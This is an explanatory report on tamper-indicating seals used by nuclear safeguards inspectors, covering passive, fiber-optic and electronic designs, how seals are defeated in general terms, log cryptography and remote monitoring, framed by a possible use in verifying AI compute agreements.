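# Tamper-indicating seals between inspections: how they work, how they are defeated, and what they could do in data centers

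## What does a seal do while inspectors are away?

A tamper-indicating seal is a device that records whether anyone has opened the thing it is attached to. Shippers and customs services put seals on cargo. Nuclear inspectors put them on casks, hatches, cabinets and their own instruments because they are away for weeks or months at a time, while the host state (the state under inspection) controls the site. Inspectors under an agreement to limit AI computing would be in much the same position, with server racks to seal instead of casks.

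In a simple example, an inspector measures the enriched uranium in a container on day 0, closes the lid, threads a wire through the lid and body, and fastens the ends inside a seal. The inspector records the seal's number and location, then leaves until day 90. In the meantime, the host state has the container, the building, the keys and as many skilled technicians as it wants to hire. On day 90, the inspector could measure the uranium again, which would cost money and disrupt the plant, or examine the seal and, if there is no sign of an opening, rely on the day-0 measurement.

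Inspectors use seals to protect continuity of knowledge, their term for unbroken assurance that an item they checked once has not changed since. The seal adds no information about the uranium itself, so any error in the day-0 measurement remains even if the seal is intact.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, is the main user of seals under a treaty. It checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its safeguards glossary lists several uses for seals besides the one in the example. Seals and cameras keep inspectors from counting the same item twice during an inventory, protect the agency's equipment and working papers, and "freeze" unmeasured material until someone can measure it.

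A broken seal on day 90 does not show that uranium is missing. A forklift may have caught the wire, or the operator may have had to open the container in an emergency. The IAEA settles such cases by verifying the material itself, so the only certain loss is the time an intact seal would have saved.

### Locks, tags and alarms

A seal records entry but, unlike a lock, does not resist or delay it. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) explains this distinction, drawing on the experience of a Los Alamos National Laboratory team that had spent 13 years trying to defeat seals. Someone with wire cutters can get into the container on day 40, and the seal has worked if the inspector can see that on day 90. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the agency's seals also give no physical protection. Barrier seals combine a lock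 and a seal, but Johnston regards them as a compromise that is the best choice for neither job. He also objects to the term "tamper-proof", partly because a seal nobody could tamper with could never show evidence of tampering.

An identification tag, such as a bar code or a radio-frequency chip, identifies a container but does not show whether it stayed shut. Johnston found that such tags are rarely much use for detecting tampering, because an intruder can generally remove and reattach them, copy them or imitate their signal.

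An ordinary seal reveals that a container was opened only when an inspector next checks it, whereas a real-time alarm alerts someone during the intrusion. If the host state opens the container on day 3 and the next inspection is on day 90, the inspector finds out on day 90 and usually cannot tell whether the container was opened on day 3 or day 89. Some electronic seals (powered seals that monitor their own closure) are closer to alarms because they log each opening and can transmit the log. Passive seals, which need no power, cannot log openings or transmit data.

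How much the delay matters depends on what the intruder can do in that time. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished metal components for a weapon. It would need one to three months if the same materials were in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from uranium enriched to less than 20%. A ninety-day gap between inspections is therefore far too long to give warning about the metal, but it may be short enough for the low-enriched uranium.

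The wait also creates what Johnston sees as the fundamental problem with conventional seals. The mark left by an opening has to survive until the inspection, and the person with the most reason to remove it can reach it that whole time.

### What a sealing system needs

The IAEA treats the seal as one part of a sealing system, along with the containment (the walls and lid around the material) and the means of attachment, such as the wire. An inspector has to examine all three. The ninety-day example works only if there is a closure that cannot be bypassed, a unique identifier, a lasting record of opening, and a reader.

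Even a perfect seal on a container's lid is useless if the host state can get in through the bottom, so the inspector on day 90 checks the container as well as the seal. Some surfaces are hard to reach, such as the underside of a spent fuel cask. The IAEA can run a seal between the cask and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the cask, and the inspector doesn't need to lift it to check the underside.

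The seal must also be one of a kind. Otherwise the host state could cut it off, take what it wanted and fit an identical one. A serial number helps with record-keeping, but a forger can reproduce it. Inspectors therefore want each seal to have a unique identifier, a feature meant to be impossible to copy, such as a pattern of random scratches inside a metal cap.

A seal also has to record any entry. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, calls for evidence of entry that is "non-erasable" and "unambiguous". If an intruder can erase the mark, inspectors won't find it when they return on day 90. If cold or vibration could have made the same mark, inspectors and the host state will end up arguing over what caused it.

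A seal gives inspectors no assurance until someone checks it. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had set the first goal of any visit to Iran: to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. The material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, by the agency's estimate of the stock before the war. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, by 13 November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. After seventeen months without an inspection, the agency cannot tell whether any seals that survive there are intact or broken.

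The IAEA classes an inspector's reading of a seal as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering. To simplify its calculations, the agency often assumes that such tests produce no mistakes, which is a large assumption when the opponent is skilled. Some of its sample-size calculations do allow for mistakes.

### What counts as a defeat

An intruder defeats a seal by opening it and then resealing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, in a way that the inspection method in use does not detect. Cutting the seal off and taking the uranium does not count as a defeat, because the inspector will find the seal damaged or missing on day 90.

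The definition includes the words "the inspection in use" because whether a seal can be defeated depends on how it will be inspected. Suppose the host state opens the container on day 40 and fits a lookalike seal with the right number on it. If the inspector on day 90 only reads the number, the host state has defeated the seal. But if the inspector removes the seal and a laboratory compares the scratches inside the cap with a photograph from day 0, the comparison will expose the lookalike.

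The definition also excludes some problems. A state that goes in through the container wall defeats the sealing system but not the seal. A state that breaks the seal and reports an accident has not defeated it either, and the IAEA expects states to report such breakages by the fastest means available. After one accident, inspectors have to remeasure the contents. Monthly accidents would be a political problem that better seals would not solve.

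### Why the procedures count as part of the seal

A seal's use protocol is everything people do with it, from purchase and storage through installation and inspection to removal and record keeping. Johnston includes training, the response to evidence of tampering, and unofficial procedures as well as official ones. He thinks a seal's effectiveness depends critically on this protocol.

The reason is that an opponent can choose where to attack. The Los Alamos team identified at least 105 types of attack on seals, most of which fall into ten categories, and several of those categories have little to do with the closed seal on its container. An intruder can weaken a seal before it is installed, alter the recorded serial number, interfere with the device that reads the seal, or make sure the door isn't properly shut when the seal goes on. In the ninety-day example, the host state may therefore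 have opportunities before day 0, if the seals spent a night in an unguarded office, and after day 90, if a used seal has to travel back to Vienna for examination.

Inspectors can also fail without an adversary's interference. Johnston uses the term "gundecking" for claiming to have checked a seal without doing so, and he cites a maxim that nobody uses any security device properly all the time. In his view, defeating a seal mainly means fooling people, even when the seal is electronic and an automated reader checks it.

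Some protocol changes are mundane. When the IAEA introduced a new passive seal in 2022, it gave inspectors a handheld reader that automatically records where, when and by whom each seal was attached and checked, information the agency had previously managed by hand. Inspectors can also verify the seal in situ, checking its identity and integrity where it hangs, which removes the risk of something going wrong on the journey to headquarters.

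### Cameras, and the number of seals

The IAEA seldom relies on seals alone. It uses them alongside surveillance cameras to supplement its accounting for nuclear material. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers a credible route for removing it with two devices that work independently and share no weakness. These may be a seal and a camera, two different types of seal, or two surveillance systems that use different techniques.

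In the example, a camera over the container would take pictures often enough that any movement of the container would appear in at least two frames. If the lights fail, the pictures become inconclusive, but the seal still works. Using both devices is worthwhile if they fail independently. Suppose the host state has a one-in-five chance of getting past each device unnoticed. If those chances are independent, it has a one-in-twenty-five chance of getting past both. If a single corrupt technician can defeat both devices, the second adds almost nothing.

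The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021 and, by its own count, 26,000 in 2023. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports more than 24,000 in 2025, along with nearly 1,400 cameras maintained and nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. The decline may be partly due to lost access in Iran. Laser systems that detect intrusion into a whole storage area may also have contributed. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) presents them as an efficient alternative to sealing casks one by one.

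These numbers limit how elaborate an inspection can be. At 24,000 seals a year, ten extra minutes per seal would add 4,000 hours of work, some of it close to radioactive material.

### Reliability and security

A seal that keeps working may still fail to reveal a deliberate intruder, and people can easily mistake good evidence of its reliability for evidence of its security.

Seals need to be reliable because they hang unattended for months or years, sometimes in heat, cold or radiation. A seal that fails without being tampered with produces either a false alarm or no usable record. Hymel's list of desirable features includes independence from the facility operator's power supply. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reported availability above 99.9% for its electronic seals, digital cameras and other installed systems. It also said such equipment played a vital role in maintaining continuity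 of knowledge where inspectors had trouble getting in, particularly in Ukraine.

The agency defines that availability figure as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of system uses, so fewer than one use in a thousand ended in a breakdown. Suppose the host state defeated an electronic seal on day 40, and on day 90 the seal still reports an unbroken closure. The system has not broken down, so the formula counts this as a successful use. The figure could be 99.9% whether intruders had defeated none of the seals or a hundred of them.

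Ordinary product testing has the same limit. Johnston thinks testing seals for mechanical strength, durability and quality control is useful, but he distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, which is a deliberate search for ways to defeat a device or its use protocol, and for countermeasures. Breakdowns from weather and wear are roughly random, so last year's rate predicts next year's fairly well. An intruder, however, chooses the method, the moment and the seal. Successful defeats also go unrecorded, so the only way to learn about them in advance is to have capable people attempt them.

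The IAEA first validates that a piece of equipment meets its design requirements, and assesses its vulnerabilities later, as part of authorizing it for use. Johnston warns against treating a vulnerability assessment as an exam that a seal can pass, and calls one that finds no vulnerabilities worthless. His team could defeat every seal it had studied by 2005, and he expected that always to be so. But he also reported that simple, inexpensive countermeasures could almost always make a given seal dramatically better at detecting tampering.

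## How do passive seals work?

A passive seal has no power supply, so the only evidence of an opening is physical damage to the seal or a mismatch between the seal and the record inspectors made before they left. For decades the IAEA's standard passive seal was the metal cup seal (also called CAPS or E-CAP), a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. The agency began using it in 1966, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), and adapted it from a US Internal Revenue Service seal. A replacement is now coming into service, but the old seal is still worth examining because the newer designs are mostly attempts to fix its faults.

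### The metal cup seal

Before day 0 of the ninety-day example, agency staff scratch and solder the inside of the seal and take an image of the result at headquarters in Vienna, Heidi Smartt, a seal researcher at Sandia, told Nuclear Engineering International. The marks are so irregular that even the person who made them would struggle to reproduce them. Closing the seal hides them, and the image stays in Vienna, so a forger would have to open the genuine seal to learn which marks to copy.

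On day 0 the inspector threads a wire through the container's lid and body, then passes both ends through two holes in one half of the cup. The inspector runs the ends through a grommet (a small sleeve), crimps it around them, trims the excess and snaps the two halves of the cup together (Tanner, Undem and colleagues, 2002, *TID Environmental Performance Testing*). The crimp keeps anyone from sliding the wire out, and the closed cup blocks access to the crimp. The rest of the wire is outside the cup, where someone could cut and splice it. In 2013 Sandia described research into an instrument that would use eddy currents to find such splices.

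On day 90 the inspector examines the wire and the container and tugs on the seal. This catches crude openings, but it cannot show that the seal is the original, because the marks are inside it. So the inspector cuts the wire, packs the old seal and wire to send to Vienna, and fits a new seal to the container.

At headquarters, staff open the cup and compare the marks with the image to establish whether this is the seal the agency sent out. They also look for signs that someone has opened it. They touch the seal, study it and decide whether anything about its appearance worries them, a check that Smartt calls relatively subjective. If the host state managed to open the genuine seal and close it again, the marks would still match, and only the examiner's judgment could reveal the defeat.

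### What the trip to Vienna costs

The metal in each seal costs perhaps a dollar. Smartt estimates that examining the returned seals takes the agency about two staff. Sandia put the agency's use at about 18,000 metal seals a year, so each examiner would handle 9,000. Over 220 eight-hour working days, that allows just under twelve minutes per seal. If each examiner cost the agency $150,000 a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the examination would cost about $17 per seal. This excludes the cost of transport and of the radiation check that the IAEA performs on seals coming back from the field.

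The delay also weakens security. Suppose the host state fits a counterfeit seal on day 40. On day 90 the inspector sees nothing wrong, puts a genuine new seal on the container and leaves. The laboratory examines the counterfeit three weeks later, on day 111. By then, the new seal has been protecting whatever was in the container on day 90, which may not be what the inspector measured on day 0. Three weeks is also longer than a well-prepared state would need to turn plutonium metal into weapon components.

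Another drawback of cutting the seal is that the agency can authenticate each one only once. An inspector who wants a full check halfway through the ninety days has to cut the seal and install a new one.

The design has lasted anyway because it is small, light, sturdy and cheap. In 2002, Tanner and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recommended it for containers of weapons-grade material at Mayak, a Russian store with a planned life of fifty years. They preferred it to a version with an electronic identification chip, partly because they thought the chip's reader and software might become obsolete while the store was still in use.

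### Adhesive seals

An adhesive seal is a label that an inspector sticks across a joint, such as the gap between a cabinet door and its frame. Tanner and colleagues tested five commercial adhesive seals, which show removal in different ways. In one, lifting the label breaks up a brittle layer containing glass beads. In another, the layers separate and expose a honeycomb pattern.

These labels are cheap and easy to apply, and the IAEA used about 12,000 a year as of Sandia's 2013 overview. But Sandia listed them only for uses lasting 24 hours or less, and Tanner and colleagues suggested them for securing equipment while inspectors are at lunch.

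Adhesive seals are the weakest of the common types because they rely entirely on a surface bond. An intruder who can lift the label whole and put it back has defeated the seal, whereas the wire of a loop seal passes through the parts it holds shut, so the intruder has to deal with the wire or the seal body. Sandia mentioned research into inks that would change color permanently if someone used solvents or extreme temperatures on the label, which suggests that these methods are the main concern. Another weakness is that the identifier is often only a printed serial number or bar code.

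Labels also sit where passing equipment can scrape them. Tanner and colleagues advised against using labels on the Mayak containers because they expected rough handling to damage the labels. The labels had done well, with minor exceptions, in laboratory durability tests, which covered heat, humidity, radiation and mechanical tests. A separate team at Los Alamos assessed vulnerabilities.

### A seal that inspectors can check on the spot

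By 2020 the IAEA was distributing and verifying more than 15,000 metal seals a year. That June its procurement notice, *Field-Verifiable Passive Loop Seal* (2020), invited companies and individuals to propose a successor. An accompanying IAEA article, *Safeguarding the Future*, asked whether inspectors could authenticate a seal without breaking it and whether new materials could make tampering more obvious. Inspectors could already check the agency's Cobra, a passive fiber-optic seal, in place, but it cost about a hundred dollars and took longer to install.

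The roughly 40 published requirements included in-situ verification, a unique identifier, a seal body that shows tampering, and as few external tools as possible. Some set physical limits. One, quoted in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), requires the seal to keep its grip on the wire under a constant load of at least 30 kg.

*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes, from inside the agency, the work of replacing a seal that had become part of the culture of safeguards. The team had to balance cost, security and usability. The old seal's age was itself a reason to replace it, because adversaries have decades to study a design that stays in service that long.

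The agency's engineers produced the successor, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS). It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, and its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. An inspector can attach it without tools, and it needs no maintenance.

The seal's handheld reader has its own software, lens and light. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains how inspectors use it. On day 0 the inspector enters the seal's location and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters with the other details. On day 90 the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new photographs with the old ones. If they don't match, the inspector finds out while still beside the container, with the operator there to answer questions, and can start arranging to remeasure the contents that day instead of three weeks later.

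Checking a seal in place changes what protects its identifier. A forger could not see the marks in a metal cup without opening it. But if an inspector can photograph the etched patterns on a closed seal, the host state can presumably photograph them too, on any of the ninety days, unless the reader's light brings out features that an ordinary camera misses. Protection then depends mainly on how hard the pattern is to reproduce and how small a difference the reader can detect. The IAEA says nobody can replicate or replace the parts without detection. Nicolette Seyffert, who worked on introducing the seal, said the reader makes tampering "immediately obvious". Both claims come from the people who developed the seal, so they are weaker evidence than the result of a determined attempt to defeat it.

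The new seal also depends on a specialized reader and its software, and Tanner and colleagues disliked the chip at Mayak for the same kind of dependence. This is less of a problem for an agency that can update its readers every few years than for a storage site with a fifty-year plan.

Replacement has been slow, and many containers probably still have the old metal seal. The IAEA made a first batch of the new seals for pilot use in 2022, planned wider use from 2023, and intends eventually to retire the metal seal. In August 2025 its Director General reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the old one. The agency's yearly totals of verified seals combine all types, so they don't show how many metal seals have been replaced.

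### Puck, a seal that turns black

Sandia used the 2020 requirements as a guide for an experimental seal called Puck, though the IAEA is not a customer for it. Puck was meant to reveal tampering through a change so obvious that an inspector could hardly miss it, rather than rely on an examiner's subjective judgment.

*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear plastic disc, 30 mm across and 15 mm high, filled with chopped-up water beads in several colors. The beads are made of the absorbent material in diapers and hold a solution of L-DOPA, which forms a dark pigment similar to melanin when it meets oxygen. The seal is assembled in an air-free glovebox. As long as the shell stays airtight, an inspector sees a random arrangement of colored fragments, which serves as the seal's unique identifier. If someone drills into the shell, air gets in and the fragments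 turn black permanently.

The wire was the hardest part of the design, since it has to pass through the shell without letting in air. It pierces soft, rubber-like plugs that close around it. Inside, small teeth let the wire slide only one way, as in a cable tie. If someone pulls hard enough on the wire, a hollow cone within the body collapses and air enters. Either breaking the shell or removing the wire should therefore turn the seal black.

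Cody Corbin, a chemist on the project, told Nuclear Engineering International that the change begins to show within about an hour and is very easy to see after a day. That is fast enough for an inspector who will not be back for months. Corbin also said a surveillance camera in the room might pick up a blackened seal, so the agency could send someone early. Passive seals do not normally give that sort of warning.

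The researchers assembled 83 Pucks for testing. One gave a false alarm when it came out of the glovebox, and another four changed color after the researchers inserted the wire. In total, 6% of the batch gave false alarms before any tampering. When the researchers removed wires from working Pucks, the seals turned black as intended.

Failures at this stage would be a nuisance in the field, but fairly easy to fix. During development, most false alarms appeared within two hours of a Puck's first contact with air. If failures after wire insertion appear as quickly, an inspector who stays that long can replace the bad seal. The seals also proved tough, although Sandia tested them over a much narrower temperature range than the IAEA had asked for.

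| IAEA requirement | What White and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Seal body survives a drop of 1.2 m | No damage after drops of 1, 2 and 3 m |
| Seal body survives a person stepping on it | No damage under forces of up to 350 pounds |
| Seal withstands −50 to +150 °C for up to three years | Tested at −30 to +70 °C for up to four days; seals darkened at 55 and 70 °C |

The more serious problem was that untouched Pucks darkened after a few months on a shelf at room temperature. To find out why, the researchers built 85 more in 17 variations, changing the number of plugs, the filling and the coating. Every Puck with a plug aged significantly, and some became dark enough within three to four months for an inspector to mistake them for opened seals. Only those without plugs still looked fresh after four months, but they cannot take a wire and so cannot work as loop seals.

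In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, a slide presentation on the same work, White (2024) reported 5 false alarms after 3 days and about 20 after 128 days. The slides list 14 variations instead of 17, so the later count is between 24% and 29% of the seals, depending on which number is correct. The researchers suspect that the plug material dries out, becomes brittle and porous, and lets in traces of air. They were looking for a better rubber.

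### Sensitivity and false alarms

Puck's filling turns black within an hour or two of someone drilling a 1.6 mm hole. Its weakness is that the same chemistry will also react to a much smaller leak over a hundred days.

Suppose inspectors return after 128 days to 1,000 containers sealed with Pucks, and the host state has opened one of them. If a quarter of the seals have darkened with age, the inspectors will find about 250 dark seals, at most one of which is on the opened container. They can remeasure the contents of all 250 containers, which is a quarter of the work the seals were meant to save. Or they can remeasure only the containers whose seals are completely black, and risk accepting an opened one whose seal merely looks old. After a few inspections with no violations, they would be strongly tempted to do the second.

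A seal that has darkened too far may also be unable to show tampering. The researchers put eight Pucks in and around a neutron source for twelve days. Those touching the source turned almost completely black, and drilling into them afterward made no visible difference. Such a seal gives a false alarm and would also miss a real opening. Pucks kept 15 to 20 cm away looked like unexposed ones and turned fully black within half an hour of drilling. Pucks that heat had only partly darkened also still responded.

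Aging makes a seal harder to check, because the inspector's reference photograph shows it on day 0 and nobody knows exactly how that particular seal should look on day 90. The pattern that identifies the seal also becomes harder to compare as the colors fade into brown. It seems optimistic to suggest, as White's slides do, that aging might even help because a forger would have to imitate it.

Metal seals don't react to air, but they also produce false alarms. When Tanner and colleagues put seals through pull, drop and vibration tests, a significant number of the wire loop seals failed, mainly because of the type of grommet.

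Small tests also cannot show that false alarms will be rare. Tanner and colleagues used 70 seals of each type and calculated that, even if all 70 passed, the test would show with 90% confidence only that the true failure rate was below 3.2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would have taken 230 seals without a failure. Sandia's batch of 83 Pucks was not much larger than the batches of 70. At 18,000 seals a year, a 3.2% failure rate would mean 576 failed seals, each needing an explanation or a new measurement.

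A second, separate indication can reduce the ambiguity. Sandia developed a larger version of the Puck seal with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called Puck/SAW, which adds a surface acoustic wave chip to the color-changing body. The chip needs no battery, and a reader can use it from a distance to identify the seal and check whether the wire is still continuous. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* explains that the teams designed the seal for dry stores of spent nuclear fuel, where inspectors have many containers to check and are exposed to radiation as they work.

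The chip could also help inspectors work out why a seal is dark. If the wire is unbroken, age becomes a more likely cause, although someone could have drilled into the body without touching the wire.

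## How do fiber-optic and electronic seals work?

A fiber-optic seal is a loop seal that uses an optical fiber, a thread of glass or plastic that carries light, instead of a wire. An inspector can shine a light through the loop to check that it is unbroken. A battery-powered seal can make this check itself, several times a second, for as long as the inspector is away.

### Cobra, a fiber seal without a battery

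The IAEA's Cobra seal is passive, and its loop is a bundle of plastic fibers. On day 0 of the ninety-day example, the inspector passes the bundle through the container's lid and body and fixes both ends inside a plastic seal body. Hymel explains that closing the seal body pushes a blade into the bundle, which cuts an arbitrary selection of strands. The intact strands still carry light around the loop, while the cut ones carry less or none. Under a light, the ends therefore show a random pattern of bright and dark spots that uniquely identifies the seal.

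The inspector puts the closed seal into a holder with a built-in camera and takes a magnified reference picture. On day 90, the inspector takes another picture in the same way and compares the two. If they match, the seal can stay in place for another 90 days.

Because the light travels around the whole loop, the picture can be used to check the fibers outside the seal body as well as the ends inside it. The scratches in a metal cup seal show nothing about the wire outside the cup. Someone who cut a Cobra loop and rejoined it would presumably have to line up every strand with its other half. A later version, Cobra V, also has reflective metal particles scattered randomly through its plastic body. According to the IAEA handbook, the particles appear in the same picture as the fibers, so a forger would have to copy two random patterns.

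According to Hymel, the agency used about 1,200 Cobra seals a year, a fifteenth as many as metal seals. Cobra seals cost more, take longer to install and are sensitive to radiation, although they withstand most other conditions well. For spent fuel under water, the IAEA has bolts that contain randomly arranged metal discs. An inspector identifies each bolt by its ultrasonic echo, and a part inside breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt. These bolts are insensitive to radiation and can last for decades.

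### From a pulse of light to a log entry

An electronic seal tests its own loop and has a clock, so it can indicate when someone opened it, whereas inspectors can't tell when a Cobra seal that fails the comparison on day 90 was opened. The IAEA's handbook describes one electronic seal, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), in some detail.

A laser in the seal body sends a pulse of light into the loop about every 125 milliseconds, or about 62 million times in 90 days, and the seal checks that each pulse comes out at the other end. Suppose the host state disconnects the fiber at 2:10 a.m. on day 40 and reconnects it at 2:35. The next pulse fails to arrive, so the seal records the date and time, and it makes another entry when the light returns. On day 90 the inspector connects a reader to the seal and finds one 25-minute opening on day 40.

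The inspector can now ask the operator about a particular night, compare the answer with the maintenance records and look at the camera's pictures from those 25 minutes. An electronic seal can also trigger the agency's newer cameras to take a picture as soon as the loop opens.

The log also makes the seal reusable, since an authorized opening only adds an entry. The IAEA lets the operator or the state's staff attach an EOSS seal, provided that inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. This can save a visit, but the inspectors then need other evidence, such as camera pictures, of what was in the container when it was closed.

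An intruder who wants to avoid a log entry has to get past either the fiber or the electronics. The fiber is 9 micrometers across, about a tenth of the width of a human hair, and the IAEA wrote in 2011 that nobody knew how to splice it between two pulses. How reassuring that was depends on how hard people had tried, and fiber tools have presumably improved since. The agency evidently wanted more protection, since its development plan, *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, included joint tests of an inexpensive Los Alamos technique for detecting tampering with this type of fiber.

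Microswitches monitor the EOSS case, and a foil of very thin wires covers its inner surface to detect drilling. If anyone opens the case, the seal erases the cryptographic keys (secret numbers) it needs to authenticate its records and becomes unusable. A backup battery that lasts about ten years holds enough power in reserve for the erasure. Sandia's electronic seals also destroy their keys, then switch to a default key that inspectors recognize as a sign of possible tampering.

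### Who has to hold a secret?

The log stays in the host state's building for ninety days, and it is useful only if the inspector can tell that nobody has rewritten it. The seal adds a code to each record, calculated from the record and a key. If anyone alters the record, the code no longer matches.

In the simpler method, called symmetric cryptography, the seal and the inspector's reader hold the same key. *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities* (Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn) describes the Ceramic Seal, a prototype that works this way. The seal calculates each code from the key, its identification number, the time and a message count that never repeats. The reader uses its copy of the key to check the code. The count and the time prevent the host state from saving a genuine "closed" message and passing it off later as a new one.

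The drawback is that anyone with the key to check a record can also forge one. If the host state copies the key from a reader in an inspector's luggage, it can write a valid log for a container it has emptied. So inspectors have to guard the reader as carefully as the seal.

They also have many keys to look after. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes four generations of a Sandia seal, starting with the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA). Each RMSA seal has two secret keys, one for authenticating messages and one for encrypting them. Staff load both keys by hand, first into the seal and then into the inspectors' data system. A site with 1,000 such seals would therefore have 2,000 secret keys, each stored in at least two places.

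A seal that uses asymmetric cryptography generates its own pair of keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key and uses it to sign its records. The reader holds only public keys, which can check signatures but not make them, so a thief who steals the reader cannot use its keys to forge a record. The seal erases its private key if it detects an intrusion.

Public-key signatures could also help settle disputes. With a shared key, inspectors cannot let the host state check the log without also letting it forge entries, and the host state can claim that the inspectors used their copy of the key to invent an opening. With a public key, both sides can check records without being able to forge them, provided they trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the private key or built in some other way around it.

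The inspectors still need to be sure that a public key came from the seal. Coram and colleagues treat the facility's operator as an adversary who controls the local network. If a new seal sends its public key over that network, the operator can substitute its own public key, then alter the seal's later messages and re-sign them. The inspectors' system would accept the altered messages.

Sandia borrowed its solution from secure websites. Before a seal goes into the field, an inspector-controlled device called a signing authority signs the seal's public key in a secure place. The data system can then recognize a genuine public key even if it arrives over the operator's network. Inspectors need to closely guard only the signing authority's private key, instead of thousands of private keys. But anyone who stole that key could presumably pass off counterfeit seals as genuine.

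Shared keys require less computing than public-key methods and so use less battery power, which is why even the later Sandia seals still encrypt their messages with a shared key. In the fourth generation, the seal and the data system use public-key methods to agree on that key, so staff no longer have to load it by hand. Shared keys can also make the electronics simpler, and Coram and colleagues point out that inspectors who distrust the manufacturer would find it easier to examine simple electronics for hidden features.

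Neither method makes the seal's sensor better at detecting entry. A valid signature shows that the record came from the seal and that nobody has changed it. If the host state gets into the container without interrupting the light, the seal will sign an accurate record of an unbroken loop, and the inspector will wrongly conclude that nobody got in. Stronger cryptography does not solve that problem. The Los Alamos team also found that expensive seals in general were not much harder to defeat than cheap ones.

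### From VACOSS to AUAS

The IAEA's first electronic seal was the Variable Coding Seal System (VACOSS), designed in the late 1970s. Like its successors, it sent pulses of light through a fiber loop and stored a record of every opening and closing. The agency chose EOSS to replace it because EOSS was more secure and the manufacturer had stopped supporting VACOSS. Electronic seals were always a minority. Around 2006, by Hymel's count, the agency deployed about 2,000 of them a year, along with about 30,000 passive seals.

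Sandia designed RMSA for sites with many containers. *The Development and Application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array* (2010) presents it as a relatively low-cost way to keep up with monitoring needs that were growing faster than budgets. Hymel's slides show an RMSA with a public-key processor, which the first generation described by Coram and colleagues lacked, so the name seems to cover more than one version.

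The newest of the four is the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), which has started to replace EOSS. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had installed AUAS in eight facilities in four states. The word "asymmetric" in the name suggests that the seal signs its records with a private key. That would fit the approach in *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Schwier, 2014), which describes how the agency wanted its instruments to sign data with standard public-key methods and keep the private keys on certified, tamper-protected devices.

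| Seal | Monitoring and reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| VACOSS | Light pulses in a fiber loop; inspectors read the log with a palmtop computer | First IAEA electronic seal; EOSS replaced it |
| EOSS | A pulse about every 125 ms, in a loop that can be more than 1,000 m long; dedicated reader or remote link, with up to 32 seals on one connection | AUAS is replacing it |
| RMSA | Fiber loop of up to 50 m; radio link to a local collecting unit | First of four generations of Sandia seal |
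| AUAS | The IAEA finalized the design of a wireless version in 2024 | In eight facilities in four states, as of the August 2025 report |

### Reading a seal from Vienna

An RMSA seal sends its messages by radio to a collecting unit in the same building. The unit stores them and passes them to a computer on the site, which can forward them to the inspectors' headquarters over the internet. If the host state opens the container on day 40, the inspectors can find out that day. A state could make plutonium metal into weapon components within days, so a warning that waited for the next inspection could come too late to be useful.

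A prompt message helps only if inspectors can act on it. They still have to enter the country and the building to find out whether material is missing, and a state that has just opened a container without permission may delay their entry.

The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997, though mostly for cameras and radiation detectors. In 2010 it was connected to 140 camera systems and 93 radiation monitors. Its computers collected data on the condition of the equipment every night, so technicians could often deal with a failing device before it stopped. Each connection cost about as much per month as a household internet line.

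Remote links are most valuable where travel is difficult. The IAEA's safeguards at Chornobyl's central store for spent fuel rely on unattended monitors that transmit their data. The agency said in its August 2025 report that three other Ukrainian nuclear power plants had resumed sending fuel there, after the war stopped the transfers in 2022.

All this requires the host state's consent. In the same report, the agency listed an approved procedure for routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Iran, by contrast, told the agency in 2021 that from 23 February it would stop the voluntary transparency measures in its 2015 nuclear agreement, which had included continuous surveillance of the places where it made and stored centrifuges.

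A host state that has agreed to transmission can still cut a cable and blame a contractor. If the seal sends regular "all is well" messages, inspectors will notice when they stop, but won't know why. The seal also keeps its own log, so an inspector can still read on day 90 what happened on day 40, if the host state lets the inspector in.

The host state may object to encrypted messages leaving a sensitive site, because it cannot read them. As a compromise, Coram and colleagues suggest that the seal and the inspectors' system agree on a new encryption key, after which the inspectors give the operator the old key and the old messages. The operator can then read all of the seal's past messages but not its current ones.

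The order of disclosure also matters, because an operator who already knew what the instruments had recorded could write a declaration to match. In 2009 the IAEA introduced an automated system that releases an agreed set of data to the state's authorities only after the operator or the state has submitted its own encrypted declaration. The agency decides case by case whether to share data this way, and it generally does not give individual states detailed information from its equipment.

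### Batteries, radiation and breakdowns

An EOSS seal's main batteries, two lithium AA cells, last two years. At a site with 1,000 such seals, about 500 would need new batteries every year unless they had external power. According to Hymel's slides, RMSA batteries last more than five years, which would reduce the number to fewer than 200. Hymel also calls for active seals to work from −40 to +85 °C. Smartt and colleagues expected the Ceramic Seal's battery to last 12 years even under stressed conditions, but they made that estimate before their prototypes had been tested.

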